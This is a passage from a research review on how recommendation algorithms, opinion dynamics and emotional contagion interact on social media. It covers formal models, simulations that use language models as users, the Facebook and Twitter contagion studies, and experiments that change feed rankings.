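In the French model, users change both their opinions and the accounts they follow. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) studies which change happens first and how the order affects the result. Its model is theoretical and is not fitted to platform data. It has 500 users who each follow about 15 others, and opinions start evenly spread between −1 and +1.

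In the model, users move toward the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion and ignore the rest. With a set probability, they also unfollow one account whose post they ignored and follow the author of a recommended post they found acceptable. The recommender offers either the posts closest to the user's opinion or recent posts by people who share many connections with the user. Ranking only for engagement would produce the first kind of recommendation if confirmation bias alone determined what users engaged with, though the model doesn't include clicks.

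If opinions change quickly compared with the rate of unfollowing, the population splits into camps while people in different camps still follow one another. If opinions change slowly, users first sort themselves into like-minded neighbourhoods, and the camps form later. When the two rates are about equal, opinion-based recommendation favours the second sequence because it keeps suggesting new like-minded accounts to follow. In that sequence, it made users' switches come 32% earlier.

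Without reposting, populations that sorted first nearly always reached agreement eventually, but with it a substantial share stayed split. Zhao and colleagues explain that reposts keep exposing small differences of opinion that would otherwise not matter. A user may agree with someone they follow but reject something that person reposts, which gives them a reason to unfollow. Reposting increased the number of unfollows in these populations by 34%.

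Here again, opinions fragment within their starting range rather than drift to extremes. In the idealised split state that Zhao and colleagues analyse, the two camps are around −0.5 and +0.5, so people who started near the ends would have become milder. For sentiment, the useful lesson is that a researcher who measured only average opinion or mood early on could miss that users were already separating.

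### Language models as users

A language model can respond to the tone of a post, whereas an equation for opinion change treats a polite post and an insulting one alike if they express the same view. Researchers give the model a short description of a person, show it a feed and ask what that person would do. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023), an early example, compared three feeds and found that conversation across party lines was least toxic under a "bridging" feed, which highlights posts liked by people with opposing politics.

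In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated 500 users based on respondents to a large American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. The user saw ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from strangers.

After five runs, about 92% of the links joined users on the same political side. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11, so partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

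Half of each feed consisted of strangers' posts chosen for their popularity, so Larooij and Törnberg's statement that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation is not quite right. Their chronological version, which showed the strangers' posts newest first, is a better test. In that version, the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, and reposts were spread more evenly, but links were as partisan as before. Much of the inequality therefore depended on engagement ranking, but the same-party clusters formed without it.

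The chronological feed also strengthened the correlation between partisanship and influence. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more against a neutral background. A simpler possible explanation is that engagement ranking weakens the correlation by turning early luck into huge followings, which makes follower numbers vary more for reasons unrelated to partisanship. Without that added variation, the same small advantage for partisan users would produce a higher correlation, even if they gained no followers.

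They tested five other changes. Only favouring posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning clearly weakened the link between partisanship and influence. This change also raised the share of cross-party links from about 8% to 13%, but it concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. Showing more posts from the other side changed little, because users kept engaging with posts from their own. Showing heavily reposted content less often reduced inequality, though less than the chronological feed did. Hiding follower counts or biographies had little effect on the network.

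None of these runs measured changes in opinion or mood. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) measured opinion in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, using a network of 100 users discussing remote work. When a user posts, a language model updates each recipient's opinion based on that recipient's current view and stubbornness. They compared two recommendation methods. One adds 200 links at the start to a network that already has about 250. The other leaves the links unchanged and shows each post to four additional people. Both methods choose people either by shared connections alone or by shared connections and similar opinions.

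In simulations by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, users ended at an average distance of 0.80 from neutral without recommendations and 0.90 to 0.92 with them, on a scale from −1 to +1. Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, was 0.64 without recommendations and 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. Part of this increase occurred because recommendations showed each post to more people. When the researchers compared runs with equal numbers of exposures, the increase was 0.04 to 0.08.

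The larger movement toward the extremes happened before any recommendation. Given how the study draws starting opinions, users would begin roughly 0.3 from neutral on average, so the language models took them most of the way to the extremes by themselves. Averaging opinions could not produce this movement. Tests of single exchanges show where it came from. After reading a milder post from their own side, simulated users became more extreme in 18% to 23% of cases, depending on the model. After a post from the other side, they moved further toward their own in 27% to 40%. Theorists have to add these two effects, reinforcement and repulsion, to their equations deliberately, but the language models produced them without such additions. The study has no evidence that people respond this way as often.

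Neither kind of recommendation ranks by engagement, so the results are weak evidence about engagement-only feeds. In a smaller test related to emotion, adding a dismissive sentence to a post made it less persuasive, cutting the average movement toward its author from 0.23 to 0.06 among users who disagreed. The simulation did not model users' moods, so the test could not show whether hostility affects them.

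### Can they stand in for people?

One way to test a simulation is to repeat an experiment already run on people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 tweets and replaced two or four of the tweets with news. They compared the results with those of a 2024 field experiment in which Yu and colleagues led YouTube to recommend more news.

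| | Rise in news share of the feed | Rise in news share of engagement or viewing | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two news posts | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Simulation, four news posts | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |
| People on YouTube | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |

The simulations and the human experiment found effects in the same direction and of roughly the same size per extra percentage point of news. The agreement is less close than the first row suggests, because the simulation whose increase in news was nearest to the human experiment's had an effect per point 18% lower. The simulations also measured likes, shares, comments and follows, while the human experiment measured video watching.

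A third test by Li and colleagues is more worrying for simulations of ranked feeds. When they moved the two news posts to the first and third positions, engagement with news was about seven times as high as when the posts appeared at random positions. In the unmodified feed, 70% of all reactions went to the first three of 40 posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas a language model receives the whole feed as one long text, and such models are known to treat the beginning of a long text differently. If simulated users favour the top more than people do, the simulation could greatly exaggerate the effect of engagement ranking.

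Details that should be irrelevant can matter just as much. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Rewriting the same description of a player in a different format changed the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another. They argue that claims about interventions on platforms need the most thorough checks of this kind. By that standard the evidence is uneven. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues varied the language model, the topic and the network, and the main patterns generally held. Larooij and Törnberg reran only their base platform with other models, and Li and colleagues used a single model throughout. In their review of the field, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based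 Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg found that most work had not dealt adequately with validation and warned that language models may make the problem worse.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) compared text from nine language models with real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even after the models were tuned to each platform, their text remained easy to distinguish from real posts, especially by its emotional tone. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real Reddit conversations from generated ones, and its conclusion was more favourable to the models. The results are compatible because a generated conversation can convince a reader and still contain less anger than real ones do.

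Language models may also pass on less of the anger they read. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* examined almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments on Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents. Negative posts drew many more replies than others, a pattern engagement ranking would exploit, but the replies were mostly neutral, and there was little sign that negativity carried over from one day to the next. Agents posting as themselves may behave differently from models told to imitate angry people. But if simulated users also reply neutrally, a simulation could reproduce the attention that negative posts get but miss any anger that spreads between people.

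## Measurements of how emotions spread and fade online

In averaging models, people's feelings move toward the emotions they encounter and stay there until something else moves them. Researchers have tested the first assumption mainly on social media and the second mainly in the laboratory.

Psychologists often score emotions separately on valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. Schweitzer and Garcia (2010), in *An Agent-Based Model of Collective Emotions in Online Communities*, describe annoyance as low in valence and high in arousal, depression as low in both, and satisfaction as high in valence and low in arousal. Pagan and colleagues use a single scale, where an annoyed user fits near the top but a depressed one has no obvious place.

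### The Facebook experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment in which Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. One group's feeds omitted some of their friends' posts that contained a positive word, and another group's omitted some that contained a negative word. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted whenever the feed loaded, depending on the user. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds omitted a similar share of posts at random.

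The table shows how people's own posts then differed from the control group's. Overall, 3.6% of the words people wrote were positive and 1.6% were negative.

| Posts left out | Positive words | Negative words | Amount written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 points | +0.04 points | 96.7% of control |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points | 99.7% of control |

These effects are tiny: the largest is about 0.02 standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so a fall of 0.07 percentage points in the share of negative words is about one fewer negative word for every seven people.

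The feeds changed much more than the users did. If the chances of omission were spread evenly between 10% and 90%, the estimate is for a user who lost about 60% of negative posts at each viewing and whose own negative words fell by about 4%. The change in users was then about 7% of the change in their feeds. The true figure may be higher, because a missing post could reappear the next time the feed loaded. Still, 7% is close to the 10% assumed in the introductory example of a weak feedback loop, which hardly amplified an initial rise.

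The experiment also gave no sign that people are inherently drawn to negativity. Their emotional responses to seeing fewer positive posts and fewer negative posts were about equally strong. Seeing fewer positive posts reduced the amount they wrote by 3.3%, compared with 0.3% for negative posts, so a feed that maximised only the amount people wrote might well have favoured cheerful posts.

The experiment measured emotion with a program that counts words on lists of positive and negative terms, so it would count "I'm not happy" as a positive post. People may also match the tone around them without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argue that mimicry can't be the whole explanation, because seeing fewer negative posts also led people to use more positive words. But people who were only matching the tone of a more cheerful feed would also use fewer negative words and more positive ones.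 The experiment is good evidence that people's feeds affect the tone of their writing, but much weaker evidence that feeds affect their moods.

The Facebook experiment also caused a dispute over consent. Kramer and colleagues had written that users consent to such research when they accept Facebook's data policy. Cornell University, where two of the three worked or studied, said its ethics programme did not cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, writing for the journal as its editor-in-chief, defended the decision to publish and noted that the US rules on human research did not bind a private company. But he was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

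### Contagion or similar company?

Partly because of those ethical objections, Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, observed users without intervening. They randomly selected 3,800 Twitter users. For each tweet a user wrote during one week in September 2014, they collected the tweets that the accounts the user followed had posted in the previous hour. They kept only cases with at least 20 of these earlier tweets. For a baseline, they drew at random from the pool of all the earlier tweets.

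In the hour before users posted a negative tweet, 21.63% of the tweets they were exposed to were negative, 4.34 percentage points above the baseline of 17.29%. Before they posted a positive tweet, their exposure to positive tweets was 4.50 points above its baseline.

Similarity between friends could produce nearly the same result. Suppose 9% of tweets by half the users are negative, and 26% of tweets by the other half. Everyone follows only accounts with the same habits as their own, and nobody influences anybody. The baseline is then 17.5%. But about three quarters of negative tweets come from the more negative half, whose feeds are 26% negative. The average feed before a negative tweet is therefore 21.6% negative, an overexposure of 4.1 points without any contagion. Shared events, such as a team's last-minute defeat, can have a similar effect.

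Ferrara and Yang found that the average valence of users' tweets rose almost linearly with the average valence of the content they had just been exposed to. This fits an averaging model, but it also fits a population in which people follow others like themselves. Ferrara and Yang acknowledge that observation alone can't separate contagion from similarity.

The same problem affects their finding that some users are more susceptible than others. They counted a tweet as affected by contagion if its tone matched the tone that was over-represented in the previous hour. For about 20% of users, more than half of their tweets matched. The most susceptible 15% were about four times as likely to match positive content as negative, compared with 1.6 times for the least susceptible 15%. But a cheerful person who follows cheerful accounts scores highly on this measure even if nothing they read affects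 them.

More recent work avoids a weakness of these studies, which had to guess emotions from text. On the platform Vent, users choose a label for their current emotion whenever they post. Takahashi and Tsugawa (2026), in *Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent*, analysed about a million posts by 29,454 users and compared each with what had appeared in the user's timeline over the previous three hours. Each of the seven categories of emotion was over-represented in the timeline before users posted in that category. "Positivity", which covers labels such as hopeful and determined, had the largest ratio, at 1.6 times the baseline.

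Takahashi and Tsugawa take this ratio as a sign that positivity is the most infectious of the seven emotions. However, the same rise in percentage points produces a larger ratio for a rarer emotion. Positivity accounts for only 5% of posts, so a rise of three percentage points is enough to produce this ratio. The same rise in sadness, which accounts for 27%, would produce a ratio of 1.1.

They also found that highly susceptible users followed one another about eight times as often as in a randomly rewired network. If susceptibility is real, anger could spread quickly inside such clusters and hardly at all outside them. But their baseline also pools posts from all users, so groups of friends who habitually express the same emotions would look like clusters of susceptible people. The paper lists stable personal habits, similarity between friends and shared events as alternative explanations.

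### Rain in another city

*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rainfall to separate emotional contagion from similarity between friends, without changing anyone's feed. Rain raises the number of negative Facebook posts by about 1.2%, and people's moods don't affect the weather. If it rains in New York and posts by New Yorkers' friends in dry cities also become more negative, the most likely link is friendship. The analysis covered the 100 largest US cities over 1,180 days.

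Coviello and colleagues estimated that each extra negative post led to 1.29 more negative posts among the user's friends combined, and each extra positive post led to 1.75 more positive ones. The results hardly changed when the researchers allowed for posts about the weather. As expected, the next day's rain did not predict the current day's posts.

The direction of this effect is more convincing than its size. Averaging can't produce a figure above 1 for the typical user, because people have a fixed amount of attention to divide. If the multiple of 1.29 applied at every step, 100 extra negative posts would lead to 129, then 166, and keep growing without limit. In roughly comparable terms, the Facebook experiment gives about 0.07. Some difference is reasonable, since friends also influence one another through private messages and conversation, which the experiment didn't change. Even so,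 the experiment is the better guide to the effect of a feed, because it changed the feed at random.

### What people write and what they feel

All the studies so far measured what people expressed, which carries some information about what they feel. In *Sharing feelings online*, Settanni and Marengo (2015) found that, in a sample of 201 Italian Facebook users, people who reported more depression and anxiety expressed negative emotions more often. But expressed and felt emotion can also be opposite. *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users* compares the sentiment of Facebook posts with experience sampling, in which researchers ask people at intervals how they feel at that moment. Posts that mentioned chores were more positive than average, whereas people who were doing chores felt worse than average.

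Even a strong feeling may leave little trace in text. In *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?*, Fan, Varamesh and colleagues (2018) found 67,316 occasions on which Twitter users wrote that they felt bad, sad, awful or something similar. They scored the valence of these users' other tweets from around the same time on a scale from −1 to +1. According to their fitted curve, average valence was still mildly positive at the moment of the declaration, at about 0.08, and was 0.11 ten minutes later.

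A laboratory study, *The Dynamics of Emotions in Online Interaction* (Garcia, Kappas and colleagues, 2016), found a stronger but still loose connection between writers' feelings and the sentiment of their posts. Its 65 participants wrote forum posts and rated their own feelings. The fitted equation predicts that a program would detect negative content in about 67% of posts by writers with a valence of −0.5 and in 43% of posts by writers at +0.5. The writers' arousal had no detectable effect on whether the text was positive or negative, so a sentiment score would be a poor way to distinguish a furious writer from a dejected one.

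The small effects on Facebook could therefore accompany larger changes in mood, or no change at all. *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations* (2023) describes the Friedkin-Johnsen model as having a fixed "innate" opinion and an expressed one that changes. If we treat sentiment the same way, the model predicts that people will write more angrily while their temperament stays the same.

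### Models in which emotion fades

Schweitzer and Garcia built their model on the idea that emotions, unlike opinions, quickly return to neutral. In its later form, a user's valence v changes at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\gamma\,(v-b) + F + \text{random fluctuations}$$

Here b is the user's baseline, γ is the rate at which feelings return to it, and F is the effect of what the user reads. Arousal follows a similar equation. When a user's arousal passes a threshold, they post something positive or negative, depending on their valence, and their arousal drops. The posts go into a shared pool that everyone reads and that also fades with time.

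Whether a shared emotion takes hold depends on how much emotional content is in the pool. In one example, feelings fade faster than posts renew them when the pool is below 0.8. Users cluster around neutral at 0.25 and split into two groups at 17.5, one near the positive end and the other near the negative. A community can therefore stay emotional much longer than any of its members would alone, if people keep posting.

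Garcia and colleagues tested the part of the model that describes individuals on people. In two experiments, a total of 144 students read real forum threads on subjects from politics to heartbreak and rated their feelings after each one. Valence returned toward a baseline of 0.06 at a rate of 0.367 per minute, so its distance from the baseline halved in about two minutes. Arousal returned slightly faster, toward a calm −0.44. Negative threads lowered valence by about 0.14 per minute, positive threads raised it by about as much, and both raised arousal.

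Under these estimates, someone who read only negative threads would settle at a valence of about −0.35, roughly a third of the way from neutral to the bottom of the scale. Their arousal would rise only to about the middle of its scale. Both level off because emotions fade faster the further they are from baseline, until the fading cancels the effect of the threads.

The estimated decay rate is probably too high. Any rating contains some random error, so a rating that is extreme by chance is usually followed by a more ordinary one, which looks like fading even if the feeling hasn't changed. The threads were also about strangers' problems, and the reaction to an insult aimed at the reader might last longer.

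Participants were also more willing to join a discussion when their arousal was above the midpoint, so a feed that maximised replies might favour exciting content of either kind. But calmer content doesn't always reduce use. In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) edited the images in an experimental feed to make them less emotional. In a preregistered test with 188 people, the edited feed did not change the total time they spent, although those who left tended to leave earlier.

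### From one session to the next

For users to drift over weeks, some of the feeling from one session must remain when the next begins. Fan and colleagues' study of tweets suggests that little does. Negative feelings lost half their strength within 5 minutes of users tweeting how they felt, and positive ones within 11. Feelings may fade more slowly in people who read without posting, because putting a feeling into words can itself weaken it. The study's search terms also included no words for anger.

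In *Agent-based simulations of emotion spreading in online social networks*, Šuvakov, Garcia and colleagues (2012) assumed much slower fading when they simulated 3,321 MySpace users. They set the rate of fading by hand at 5% every five minutes, which gives a half-life of about 68 minutes.

Suppose each session raises a user's sentiment intensity by 0.10 and sessions are eight hours apart. If a share r of the intensity remains when the next session starts, the peak approaches 0.10/(1 − r) over many sessions.

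| Half-life of the feeling | Left after 1 hour | Left after 8 hours | Peak after many sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (Garcia and colleagues) | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.100 |
| 5 minutes (Fan and colleagues) | 0.02% | almost 0% | 0.100 |
| 68 minutes (Šuvakov and colleagues) | 54% | 0.7% | 0.101 |
| 1 day (hypothetical) | 97% | 79% | 0.48 |

Even at the slowest of the three published decay rates, the thousandth session leaves the user almost as upset as the first. The half-life would have to be about 2.3 hours for repeated sessions to add even 10% to the peak. The effect accumulates much more easily for someone who checks the feed every hour, whose peak would reach 0.22 with a 68-minute half-life.

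Online messages can keep influencing people after the feelings they provoked have faded. In the MySpace simulation, a message takes almost six hours to lose half its influence, so about 38% remains after eight hours. A user could log off angry, calm down, and return to a feed that is still hostile enough to make them angry again within minutes. A researcher who surveyed people only while they were scrolling could mistake these short spikes for a lasting change.

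The Friedkin-Johnsen anchor also pulls people back, but its steps have no fixed length in real time, and Pagan and colleagues don't specify one. The highest stubbornness for ordinary users in their networks is 0.05. A user with that value loses 5% of any departure from their starting state per step if nobody else influences them. This matches the MySpace simulation if a step is five minutes, but if a step is a day, the feeling takes about two weeks to halve.

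The anchor also pulls users back to whatever they felt when the simulation began, whereas decay returns people to their usual mood. In the 100-user network, which starts at an average of 0.78, the anchor makes the initial agitation permanent. If those users were usually calmer and had only started on a bad day, decay would lower their average, and the myopic recommender would follow it down.

### Which parts of the sentiment model hold up

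The averaging rule fits the laboratory data fairly well. If we place the negative threads at the end of the valence scale and the neutral ones in the middle, Garcia and colleagues' main estimates match a Friedkin-Johnsen model in which the user gives each minute of reading a weight of 0.14 and their own baseline a weight of 0.23. The baseline therefore outweighs the feed, whereas Pagan and colleagues give the baseline a weight of at most 0.05.

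With the laboratory weights, the stubborn extremist in the six-user example would raise the five ordinary users from 0.30 to 0.37 instead of 0.64. This result depends on where the threads belong on the scale. If they were only halfway to the negative end, the weights would be 0.28 and 0.09, and the five users would reach 0.54. In both cases, the rise would last only while people kept reading.

Reducing emotion to one number has less support. Valence and arousal respond to different features of what people read. A happy thread and an angry one both raise arousal, though they differ in valence. People can also have pleasant and unpleasant feelings at once. *Measuring affect dynamics* cites experience-sampling research in which people reported mixed emotions about a third of the time.

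The assumption that the effects last has the least support. For users to drift gradually, their baseline mood would have to move, perhaps through months of exposure to hostile posts. The Facebook experiment lasted a week, the laboratory sessions were much shorter, and neither measured whether anyone's usual mood had changed. The baseline could shift slowly even if emotions fade rapidly from minute to minute, so these measurements can't rule out a gradual drift.

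## Experiments that change how content is ranked

Engagement ranking adds to any effect of emotional posts only if it shows people more of them. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing feeds ranked in different ways, usually assigning people to the feeds at random. The experiments measure what people see, how they feel, and what they believe, including what they think of their political opponents. In several experiments, researchers greatly changed what people saw but found no change in what they believed.

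### What users saw

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. One feed held the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement ranking, and the other held the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The study did not change anyone's actual feed, so it shows how the two feeds differed at one moment but not how either affects people over time.

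The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) of the chronological tweets' ratings. The differences in sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility toward the reader's political opponents were about half as large. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The language model GPT-4 gave broadly similar ratings, so the difference doesn't depend only on how users read the tone. These results support the prediction from the simulation of French political Twitter that engagement ranking makes feeds more negative than what the accounts people follow post.

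Users rated the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed as less worth seeing than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD, although they slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets users most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same.

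In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X (formerly Twitter) to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Some participants also let a browser extension record the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one. Political activists supplied more of the algorithmic feed (27% against 22%), as did entertainment accounts (52% against 42%). Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33% and 32%. These comparisons cover political leaning and type of account, so they don't show whether the algorithmic feed was angrier.

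Engagement ranking looks worse than a chronological feed on some measures and better on others. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms.

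*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the largest experiment, conducted with TipTop, the paper's name for an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. Two million users got randomly chosen posts instead of personalised ones, while six million kept the usual feed, which the platform optimises for time spent. To identify attacks on India's Muslim minority, Kalra counted a post as toxic if it was political and software scored it as abusive.

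Over one month, users with the random feed viewed 27% fewer toxic posts than the control group's average of 19. They also spent 35% less time on the platform and viewed 14% fewer posts overall. About half of the drop in toxic views therefore came from users viewing fewer posts.

The average also combines opposite effects on different users. The random feed cut toxic views from 38 a month to about 19 among users who had previously seen the most toxic content, but raised them from 10 to 13 among those who had seen the least. On this platform, personalised ranking had been giving the second group less toxic content than random selection would, as expected from confirmation bias.

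Users partly offset the change. They shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in views, because they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Users who had previously been most exposed to toxic posts reduced their overall viewing most, by 23%, and reported spending more time on other platforms. Kalra takes this as evidence that people have fairly fixed tastes and look for content that suits them. Some of the toxic viewing may therefore have moved to other apps, where Kalra couldn't measure it.

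### When participants' choices update the ranking

Random recommendations break the feedback loop between reactions and ranking. D'Ignazi and colleagues kept the loop and replaced the simulated users in their model with people.

The study began with 432 participants, who saw rankings that didn't respond to anyone's choices. Moving an item up one place in a list of ten made it about 9% more likely to get a click. After reading an article, 47–50% of people with extreme views said they would like or share it, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

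In the main experiment, 1,534 US participants each chose one of ten articles about the same news event and said whether they would like or share it. They did this for four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Each person's response updated the ranking that the next person saw. D'Ignazi and colleagues compared two ways of doing this:

- **Shared ranking, clicks only.** Everyone saw the same list, and likes and shares didn't count.
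- **Personalised ranking, likes and shares rewarded.** Left, centre and right users had separate lists, and a like or share earned the 100-point bonus from the simulations.

The shared and personalised rankings both use engagement, but they count different reactions. The shared ranking favoured centrist articles, which had an average position of 2.4 out of 10. With the personalised ranking, left- and right-leaning participants chose extreme news from their own side about 20% more often and centrist news 15–20% less often, while centrist participants showed no significant change. A rule against "engagement ranking" would cover both systems.

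The number of participants makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. D'Ignazi and colleagues' significance tests treat every click as independent, but people using the same list influence one another through it, and early choices can affect a whole run. The researchers ran each system only three times per topic. Even if all three runs of one system produced more extreme choices than all three of the other, this would happen by chance one time in 20. Choices became more extreme on all four topics, which is more reassuring, though the increase was not significant for climate change. The experiment also changed personalisation and the reward for likes and shares together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

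Participants' choices changed the ranking, which then affected what later participants chose. But each person saw each topic only once, so the experiment couldn't show whether this feedback loop changes people's views or moods.

### How users felt

In Milli and colleagues' study, users also reported how each tweet made them feel. Engagement-ranked tweets made users 0.27 SD angrier than chronological ones did, and slightly sadder and more anxious, but also 0.12 SD happier. The ranking seems to have selected tweets that provoked several kinds of feeling.

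Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, asked people how they felt while they scrolled, which comes closer to measuring mood than recording a reaction to one tweet. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 US Democrats and Republicans completed their experiment on X. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence, and marked a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. About 11% of the posts people saw met this standard.

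After three days without changes, a browser extension altered people's feeds for seven days. It moved hostile posts down in some feeds and added hostile posts to others. Each group had its own control group, and the table gives the differences between them in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
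| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth toward the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |

A 91% fall in exposure and a 23% rise had equally large effects on anger, probably because of where the questions appeared. The extension placed them just after the spot where it had added or removed a hostile post. In both cases, Piccardi and colleagues were largely comparing people who had just passed a hostile post with people who hadn't. The five-point difference is therefore probably closer to the immediate effect of one post than to the effect of a week's exposure.

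After the experiment, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in emotions and concluded that the effects were probably short-lived. This fits the laboratory evidence that feelings fade within minutes. But the final survey measured how often people had felt each emotion on social media during the past week, not how they felt at that moment. It offered five possible answers and may have been too coarse to detect a five-point change.

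Two longer experiments come closer to testing for a lasting change in mood. One, by Gauthier and colleagues, found no significant effect on wellbeing after seven weeks. The estimated effect of switching to the algorithmic feed was a 0.03 SD decline in wellbeing, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a decline of about 0.10 SD.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, also found no effect on wellbeing. Their experiment included 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X and lasted up to six months around the 2024 US election. They compared the platforms' usual feeds with five alternatives:

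- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
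- The last added posts from 95 news sources, up to 15% of the feed.

People with the alternative feeds, which were designed to reduce hostility, reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.04 SD on average. The decline came mainly from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued.

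These results are weak evidence against a large, gradual drift in mood, because general questions about wellbeing could miss a small rise in anger. Also, none of the alternatives was designed only to make the feed calmer.

### What users came to believe

Most of these experiments measured affective polarisation, the tendency to feel warmer toward one's own party than toward the other. In Milli and colleagues' study, engagement-ranked tweets worsened users' opinion of their political opponents by 0.17 SD, but only as an immediate response to each tweet. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the effect lasted at least until the final survey, which most participants took the day after the experiment ended. Attitudes toward the other party may therefore outlast the anger that comes with them, though the two measures differ too much to be sure.

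Over a longer period, Stray and colleagues' alternative feeds reduced the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 points out of 100. People became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. Only the feed that moved down insults and outrage and the feed that added news had significant effects individually. The average effect was barely significant, and the study tested ten main outcomes, so the result could plausibly be due to chance. This is somewhat less likely because all five feeds changed polarisation in the same direction.

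Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation but a clear effect on political opinions. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed became more conservative by 0.12 SD on policy priorities and current events. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. This is a shift in average opinion rather than a widening gap between two camps.

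Turning the algorithm off didn't reverse the shift. People who already used the algorithmic feed held much the same opinions whether or not they switched to the chronological one. This group was about three times as large as the group that started on the chronological feed, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative political activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Those posts would keep arriving after the algorithm was turned off. Alternatively, people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may have responded differently to the same content. The researchers adjusted for age, education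 and similar traits but couldn't adjust for personality.

The Friedkin-Johnsen models of recommenders keep the influence weights between users fixed, so a feed in these models can't change whom people listen to. If a real feed also changes whom people listen to, removing the feed doesn't undo its effects.

Kalra surveyed more than 8,000 TipTop users and found no difference in political attitudes between those with random and personalised feeds. The survey was precise enough to rule out changes as small as five percentage points. Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for up to three months and found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that other experiments in the same project, which reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts,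 didn't change political attitudes either.

### The dispute over the 2020 studies

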